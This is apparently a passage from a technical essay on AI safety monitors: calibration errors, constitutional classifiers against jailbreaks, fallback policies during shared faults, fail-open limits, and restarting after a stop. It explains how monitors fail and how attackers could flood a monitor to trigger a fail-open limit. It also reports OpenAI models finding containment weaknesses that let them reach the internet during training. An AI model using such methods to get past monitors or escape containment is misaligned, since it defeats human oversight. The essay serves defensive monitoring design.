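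Suppose the 200 labelled bad actions come from only 10 incidents, with 20 nearly identical actions from each, and the monitor always accepts or rejects all 20 together. Its true unsafe acceptance rate is 10%, twice the 5% limit. With probability $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, it rejects all 10 incidents, makes no errors in 200 cases, and passes the test with high statistical confidence. The chance of wrongly certifying this monitor is therefore 35%, though the operator thinks it is at most 10%. Counting each incident as one case would fix the calculation, but with 10 cases even a perfect monitor would fail the test. Pollanen similarly warns that saved versions from one training run do not automatically count as independent.

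Calibration data can also come entirely from a period when the shared source was sound. For example, a certificate for the three reviewers based only on correct inventory records would no longer apply once those records became corrupt.

The reverse mistake, calibrating during a fault, can make the monitor reject almost everything. Suppose the fault gives bad actions the same low risk scores as good ones. To keep unsafe acceptance at 2%, the procedure lowers the threshold until only about 2% of all actions pass. Repairing the fault doesn't change the scores of good actions, so the monitor keeps accepting only about 18 of the 900 good actions an hour until someone recalibrates it.

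*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends conformal risk control to non-exchangeable data. But reweighting old cases cannot show how a monitor behaves under a fault that none of them contains. A more direct solution is to calibrate separately on normal data and on data from injected faults, with limits on both errors in each condition. If no setting meets both limits during a fault, the operator learns this before the fault occurs in real use.

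### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic has published figures on how it tuned one deployed monitor, its constitutional classifiers. These models screen conversations with its language model, Claude, and block harmful answers. Anthropic's *Constitutional classifiers* reports that an early prototype resisted attacks but refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run.

The first published version was much less restrictive. In automated tests, it reduced the success rate of attempts to obtain harmful answers from 86% to 4.4%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that in a sample of 5,000 Claude conversations, this version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. It also required 23.7% more computation.

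Error rates vary widely between topics, which the average doesn't show. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 26% of those from GPQA, a set of much harder questions for specialists. If questions like GPQA's made up 1% of traffic, they would add only 0.26 percentage points to the overall refusal rate, but specialists asking them would lose about a quarter of their answers. An operator who wants to protect these users needs a separate limit on their refusal rate. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of protection, so Anthropic could reduce refusals without relaxing the threshold.

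Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* describes the next version, which also changed the design to use two stages. A lightweight probe that reads Claude's internal activity screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a more powerful classifier. Anthropic reports stronger protection and a much lower refusal rate, with only about 1% extra compute.

Two stages make refusals rarer because both must flag a harmless exchange before the system blocks it. If the probe flags 5% of harmless exchanges and the second classifier wrongly blocks 2% of those, the system refuses 0.1% of harmless exchanges. The probe can therefore be quite sensitive without annoying many users. It needs to be sensitive because a harmful exchange that it misses never reaches the second classifier.

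To compare classifier designs, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) set each one to refuse 0.1% of conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats, and then measured how well it protected the model. This reverses the constrained problem and excludes any classifier that refuses everything. The researchers also found that the errors of a probe and a separate classifier are more independent than those of two separate classifiers, so pairing a probe with a classifier reduces the risk that both miss the same harmful answer.

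All of these figures come from Anthropic. The refusal rates describe ordinary use, so they do not show how many harmless conversations the system would block if one of its classifiers failed.

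## Keeping part of the system running during a shared fault

When a fault makes some of a monitor's verdicts unreliable, the operator does not always have to block every action. The operator can block only the actions that depend on the failed source, block only irreversible ones, hand decisions to a simpler system, or gather new evidence before deciding. Each option lets some good actions continue but requires information that the operator may not have.

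### Blocking by source and by reversibility

Suppose the inventory of database replicas becomes corrupt, and the monitor relies on it to judge 300 of the 1,000 actions each hour. If the operator blocks those 300, the monitor can judge the other 700 as usual. About 599 good actions and 1.4 bad ones then run each hour, compared with 855 good and 2 bad in normal operation and none in a complete stop.

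Like the gate based on the structural cut, the software needs a record of which sources each verdict used. This approach fails when a dependency is missing from the records. Suppose 70 of the remaining 700 actions also rely on the inventory, perhaps through a cached copy, and the monitor accepts good and bad ones alike at its usual rate of 86%. The number of bad actions that run then rises from 1.4 to about 7 an hour.

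A partial block also has to cover actions that interact. He and Yu's *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums*, the paper with the database failover, describes a control layer that can lose contact with a machine before learning whether an action took effect. When this happens, the layer blocks any further action that could conflict with the first, such as a second claim on the same storage pool, but lets unrelated actions continue. The block has no time limit and lasts until someone establishes whether the first action took effect.

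Handling each resource separately also prevents a flood of alerts about one resource from stopping work on the others. In a software test, He and Yu sent 640 alerts at once, 32 for each of 20 resources, and their system approved the right action for all 20. When more than 64 alerts concerned a single resource, it rejected the excess.

An operator can also sort actions by whether they can be undone. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) makes reversibility one of five criteria for how much autonomy an AI system should have over an action. The others are the action's consequences, urgency, ease of verification, and exposure to attackers.

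Suppose 800 of the 1,000 actions are reversible, 200 are irreversible, and 10% of each group are bad. A bad reversible action costs \$50 to fix, a bad irreversible one costs \$1,000, and blocking a good action of either kind costs \$10. The table shows the hourly loss while a fault prevents the monitor from telling good actions from bad.

| Policy during the fault | Reversible actions | Irreversible actions | Total |
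|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | \$4,000 | \$20,000 | \$24,000 |
| Complete stop | \$7,200 | \$1,800 | \$9,000 |
| Block only irreversible actions | \$4,000 | \$1,800 | \$5,800 |

The partial stop is the cheapest of the three, but it depends on correct labels. If one in 100 of the bad actions labelled reversible is really a permanent deletion that costs \$1 million, the partial stop loses about \$800,000 an hour.

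Whether an action is reversible can also depend on the circumstances. If the company keeps backups for seven days, staff can undo a deletion only if they notice it within that time. Under the partial stop, 80 bad reversible actions run every hour, and staff have to find them all. Even a read-only action can do permanent harm if it exposes personal information. Blocking an action can also have irreversible effects, as when a stopped Waymo car held up an ambulance.

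### Handing over to a simpler backup

A backup might be a list of permitted actions or an ordinary control program. He and Yu ran tests on a real database cluster that used one such program, Patroni, which is open-source software for managing database failover. When they killed the primary, Patroni promoted a replica on its own in about 10 seconds. When they paused automatic failover and had a language model propose the promotion under their safety checks, it took 57 to 67 seconds. They warn that the two times reflect different policies, but acknowledge that an ordinary program with the same three signals would have made the same decision. They consider such a program faster, cheaper and more reliable than a language model for small, well-structured problems.

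A simple program may handle only a narrow range of problems. In another software test, a fixed program had to justify an action by combining rules, some of them irrelevant. With 80 or more irrelevant rules, it used up its computing allowance in all eight configurations and blocked the action. A second program, which looked only for the relevant rules, succeeded in all eight. So a backup that works well for a single failover could cause a complete stop when the repair is more complicated.

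Simple rules are also not necessarily strict. In the earlier test of Semantic Quorum Assurance, fixed rules approved 34.7% of unsafe changes.

The backup may also rely on the source that misled the monitor. Ghanem proposes a ratio to measure how far a system that writes software and a system that checks it fail together. For a monitor and its backup, the equivalent is

$$\rho = \frac{\Pr(\text{both accept}\mid\text{bad action})}{\Pr(\text{monitor accepts}\mid\text{bad action})\;\Pr(\text{backup accepts}\mid\text{bad action})}$$

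If the monitor accepts 2% of bad actions, the backup accepts 10% and their errors are independent, 0.2% of bad actions get past both. If tests show that 1% get past both, the ratio of the measured rate to the rate expected under independence is 5 instead of 1, and the backup accepts half of the bad actions that the monitor accepts. Testers should measure this ratio both when the shared source is sound and when it is corrupted.

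### A pilot that blocked every repair

When the evidence is ambiguous, the system can gather more evidence before it decides. He and Yu redesigned their system around this idea after the pilot in which strict verification blocked every needed repair.

Five language models examined 40 incidents, of which 19 called for a repair and 21 called for waiting. The models used signed readings from the infrastructure to write proofs that an action was justified, and a fixed program checked the proofs. The system allowed no unsafe actions, compared with 3 when the models debated and 5 when they worked from raw readings. But it also allowed none of the 19 repairs, so a rule that rejected everything would have produced the same results.

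Lack of evidence was not the main cause. The prototype discarded 140 of the 284 proofs. Of these, 95 were valid but were discarded because the models that wrote them had voted to wait or investigate further. Another 33 matched readings to rules incorrectly, and 12 had formatting errors. The models also requested 549 *probes*, extra measurements that change nothing, and the prototype ran none of them.

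He and Yu then replayed the models' original answers under different rules. Accepting every valid proof, regardless of how its author had voted, allowed 5 of the 19 repairs. Adding probes and a routine that filled in missing proofs allowed all 19, still with no unsafe action. In the first replay with probes, however, the list of available probes revealed which readings would be useful. Without this unfair advantage, the system still made all 19 repairs but needed 108 probes instead of 43.

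The pilot therefore differs from a blind monitor, because the information was available but the software was discarding it. An operator should check for this kind of fault before relaxing a safety limit.

### Separate sources, possible explanations and probes

The redesign separately checks whether the stated reason for an action is true and whether the action would be safe under every explanation that is still possible.

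In the database example, the reason for a failover is that the primary is down. The system can test this with an ordinary database query, through a separate management connection, or by checking a lease (a claim that a working primary keeps renewing in another store). He and Yu treat these as three *failure domains*, meaning that one fault should not corrupt more than one of them.

The system requires $k$ complete proofs of the reason, no two of which share a failure domain. If the proof rules are sound and the reason is false, each proof must contain at least one false reading. These readings come from different domains, so at least $k$ domains must be wrong. The reason is therefore true as long as at most $k-1$ domains are wrong.

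The count has to use whole proofs. Suppose there are three readings and three proofs, each using a different pair of readings. Any two of these proofs share a reading, so the three count as only one.

For the safety check, an operator lists the possible explanations in advance. The primary may have crashed, it may be healthy but cut off by a network fault, or nothing may be wrong. The system discards an explanation only if $k$ separate domains contradict it. If $B$ is the set of explanations that remain, and $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ is the set of actions that are safe under explanation $s$, then an action $a$ may run only if

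$$a \in \bigcap_{s\in B} A_{\text{safe}}(s)$$

The system has to check each action against all the remaining explanations together, because comparing explanations in pairs can miss a conflict. If actions 1 and 2 are safe under the first explanation, 2 and 3 under the second, and 1 and 3 under the third, every pair of explanations shares a safe action, but no action is safe under all three. When no action is safe under every remaining explanation, the system runs the probe that should best distinguish between those explanations, or passes the decision to a person.

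Suppose the primary stops answering queries and five models propose a failover. All five cite the failed query, so their proofs count as one, but the rule in this example requires three. The primary may have crashed or the network may have failed, and a failover would be safe only after a crash. The system therefore blocks the failover and probes the management connection and the lease. If both show that the primary is down, the system has three separate proofs and has ruled out the other explanations, so it runs the failover.

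He and Yu tested the opposite case on the database cluster by cutting the query path while the primary kept its lease. The system held back the failover, and the primary completed all 20 test writes.

A strict requirement can still block good repairs. If there are three sources and the rule requires all of them, one silent source prevents any failover. Requiring two would allow a failover with one source silent, but the system would then tolerate one wrong source instead of two. Operators face the same trade-off when they set a quorum, except that here they are counting sources.

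### Results of the redesign

He and Yu wrote 36 new incidents to test the redesign. Nine required a repair, 17 required waiting, and 5 invited an action that would do no damage but had no valid reason. The last 5 were designed to break the system's assumptions, so the main results cover the other 31. In the tests below, simple programs replaced the language models. The rows with one check removed also have no probes, so they are best compared with the second row.

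| Version | Repairs made, of 9 | Unsafe actions, of 31 incidents | Unjustified actions, of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Without probes | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Separate sources not required to support an action | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Separate sources not required to rule out an explanation | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No check across explanations | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| One agent without these checks | 9 | 6 | 5 |
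| Majority vote of five agents without these checks | 9 | 6 | 5 |

Probes nearly doubled the number of repairs without allowing an unsafe action. The two source requirements prevented different failures. When the action no longer needed separate support, all five unjustified actions went ahead. When a single source could rule out an explanation, a faulty source could eliminate the true one, and only one repair ran. The single-source version also allowed six unsafe actions on the 40 pilot incidents.

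The full design has a clean safety record only in its corrected version. The first version admitted one unsafe action because it combined readings from before and after a change in the system. To prevent this, He and Yu added a check and repeated the test. They then wrote 12 more incidents, in which the corrected version made all three repairs, waited in the nine cases that required it, and admitted no unsafe actions.

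The one unjustified action in the table was a response to a storage problem that had cleared before the action took effect. He and Yu fixed this by making the system recheck such conditions when it executes an action. With that change and five live language models, the system made all nine repairs, waited in all 17 cases that required waiting, and took no unsafe or unjustified action. Without probes, the live models had made only four of the nine repairs.

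They then ran the 36 incidents five more times with each of three sets of models. No unsafe actions occurred in the 465 trials that met the assumptions, and the system made 133 of 135 needed repairs. However, those 465 trials repeat the same 31 incidents. If only the incidents count as independent, the 95% upper limit on the unsafe rate is about 9%, not the 0.6% that 465 independent trials would support.

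Usefulness was less consistent on another set of 12 incidents, which one model attempted 20 times each. Four of the incidents needed repair, and the model completed 60 of the 80 repairs, an over-rejection rate of 25%. It repaired two of the incidents every time, but the other two only 11 and 9 times out of 20. In all 20 failures, the model had left out a proof that the system would have accepted.

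A routine that supplied the missing proofs raised the result to 80 out of 80, again with no unsafe action when the assumptions held. But He and Yu had given one of the 12 incidents a faulty safety rule. The model had never submitted the proofs needed to act on that rule, so the system blocked the unsafe action in all 20 attempts. The routine applied the rule every time, and the unsafe action went ahead in all 20. He and Yu leave the routine off by default because over-rejection had been hiding the faulty rule.

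The guarantees hold only if the operator has written sound rules, listed every relevant explanation and identified the failure domains correctly. In the five incidents that broke these assumptions, the full design with simple programs admitted an unsafe action every time. With live models, it did so in 47 of 75 trials.

The design can also return to blocking everything. When He and Yu gave it 64 or more overlapping proofs against each explanation, the search reached its limit before finishing. The system then treated every explanation as still possible and blocked all the valid repairs in that test.

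He and Yu wrote and labelled all the incidents themselves. The machines in the database test shared one operating-system kernel, so the test could not show that the sources would survive a fault in shared hardware. Patroni and the lease store prevented split-brain on their own in every trial, so the physical test does not show that the new checks were needed to prevent it.

### More sources or more voters

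He and Yu's comparisons suggest that adding voters does little for safety. A majority vote of five agents allowed as many unsafe actions as a single unchecked agent, even though every agent had all the readings. Under the full design, one agent with all the readings did as well as five while making one-sixth as many calls.

With live models, extra agents made the system slightly more useful. One model made 43 of 45 needed repairs in the repeated trials, and each of the two five-model panels made all 45. Both missed repairs were for the same incident. The single model cost \$5.20, compared with \$22.27 for five copies of it. He and Yu therefore see the extra models as a way to find proofs that one model might leave out.

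Separate sources are more valuable than extra voters, because voters who share a source also share its errors. If three sources are each wrong in 5% of cases, independently of one another, a rule that requires two of them to support an action approves only about 0.7% of bad actions and blocks only about 0.7% of good ones. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) reports a test on payment approvals in which, at equal safety, a rule that counted sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments and the best rule that counted votes blocked 7.4%.

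Separate sources lose this advantage if they all depend on something that fails, such as a shared power supply or network. A second source can also be expensive or may not exist. In that case, the operator may have to block the affected actions or send them to a person who can check the facts directly.

### Fail-open limits

Load balancers, which spread incoming requests over a group of servers, have a similar problem. A load balancer tests each server regularly and stops using any that fail. If one server out of 20 fails the test, that server is probably broken. If 15 fail within a few seconds, a shared cause is much more likely, and it may be a fault in the test itself.

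Many load balancers therefore have a *fail-open limit*. When too many servers appear unhealthy at once, the load balancer ignores the tests and sends requests to every server. Envoy, an open-source load balancer, does this by default when fewer than half of its servers appear healthy. Facebook's name servers had no such limit, so they all withdrew together.

Ignoring the tests usually does little harm, even if they are right. A request to a broken server fails, but the user can often try again. Sending all the traffic to the five servers that passed could overload them as well.

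A safety monitor that suddenly rejects most actions may be faulty, but ignoring it can be much more harmful than obeying it. Suppose 90% of these sudden increases in rejections come from a fault that makes the monitor reject everything, and 10% come from an attack with 9,000 bad proposals an hour. Letting everything run during a fault adds 900 good actions and 100 bad ones an hour. During an attack, it adds 8,820 bad actions and only 45 good ones, because the working monitor already accepts the other good ones. On average, letting everything run adds about 815 good actions and 972 bad ones an hour, even though a fault is nine times as likely as an attack.

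Attackers could also use the limit to turn the monitor off. In the running example, about 850 bad proposals an hour are enough to push a working monitor's rejection rate above 50%. If the monitor fails open at that point, all the bad proposals run.

The operator can get a better trigger by regularly submitting test actions that are known to be good. If the monitor starts rejecting them, the monitor is probably at fault. An attacker can't change the result of this test just by sending more proposals. Even when the test points to a fault, the operator should fail open only for actions that do little damage and are easy to undo.

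### Restarting after a stop

A stop needs a named owner with the authority to start, narrow and end it. Ghanem argues that people should keep the last-resort authority to halt a system, because a fault may have compromised every automatic check.

The owner's authority is of little use if they respond slowly. In September 2026, OpenAI found a gap in the controls meant to keep its models off the internet during training. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that the automatic stop did not trigger and that staff ended the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert. In the running example, a blind monitor that keeps its old threshold would accept about 215 bad actions in that time.

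The owner also needs a time limit, because every hour of a complete stop creates a review backlog that takes about 14 hours to clear. The limit should force a decision and should not restart the system automatically. After an hour, for example, the owner might have to narrow the stop, hand over to a backup, or give a senior manager a reason to extend the stop.

Restarting a stopped system requires a condition that someone can check. OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Rediff's *OpenAI Halts AI Model Training Over Internet Access Breach* (2026) quotes the company as saying the pause would last until it had "validated that the gap is resolved and performed additional red-teaming of the system". Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI also said it would not resume training the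 model involved.

According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI restarted training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, explains that the company used its strongest models to attack the new containment. The Tribune reports that these models found previously unknown weaknesses, some of which let them reach the internet, and that OpenAI fixed them before restarting. If the company had closed only the original gap, it would have restarted with those weaknesses still in place.

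The public evidence that OpenAI met its condition comes mainly from OpenAI. The outside organisations METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in its internal systems in a separate review earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. An operator could strengthen a restart condition by requiring someone outside the team to confirm the repair.

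Human review of a random sample of blocked actions can provide evidence that a repair to the monitor has worked. During a complete stop, reviewers who can clear 200 cases an hour could take a random 200 of the 1,000 blocked actions. On average, they would label 180 good actions, which could then run, and 20 bad ones. Sampling also avoids the lock-in that occurs when a monitor learns only from actions it accepts. Reviewers should decide before they see the monitor's verdict because, as Ghanem notes, a person who reads a machine's verdict first is no longer independent of it.

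The repaired monitor can judge the same 200 actions without controlling whether they run. At its old threshold, a monitor that was still blind would accept about 17 of the 20 bad actions, while a fully repaired one would usually accept none or one. If the operator reopens when the monitor accepts at most two bad actions, a fully repaired monitor passes 99% of the time, but a partly repaired one that accepts 20% of bad actions also passes about one time in five.

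A larger sample would be more reliable but would prolong the stop. To support a 2% limit, the monitor would have to judge 149 bad cases without an error, and collecting them would take more than seven hours. Even a monitor that had returned exactly to its normal 2% error rate would fail that test 95% of the time. It is more practical to use the small sample to rule out a serious fault and then reopen gradually.

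The operator could begin by letting the monitor decide a random 10% of actions while the rest stay blocked or go to review. Even if the monitor accepted 20% of bad actions, only about 2 an hour would run, as many as in normal operation. If the results are good, the operator can raise the share to 50% and then to 100%, adding irreversible actions last. The software should make the random choice only once for each action. If it chose again at every attempt, an agent that proposed the same bad action ten times would have a 65% chance of reaching the monitor at least once.

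OpenAI also restored only part of its system, resuming training without internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) states that frontier training still runs without a live connection. A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.
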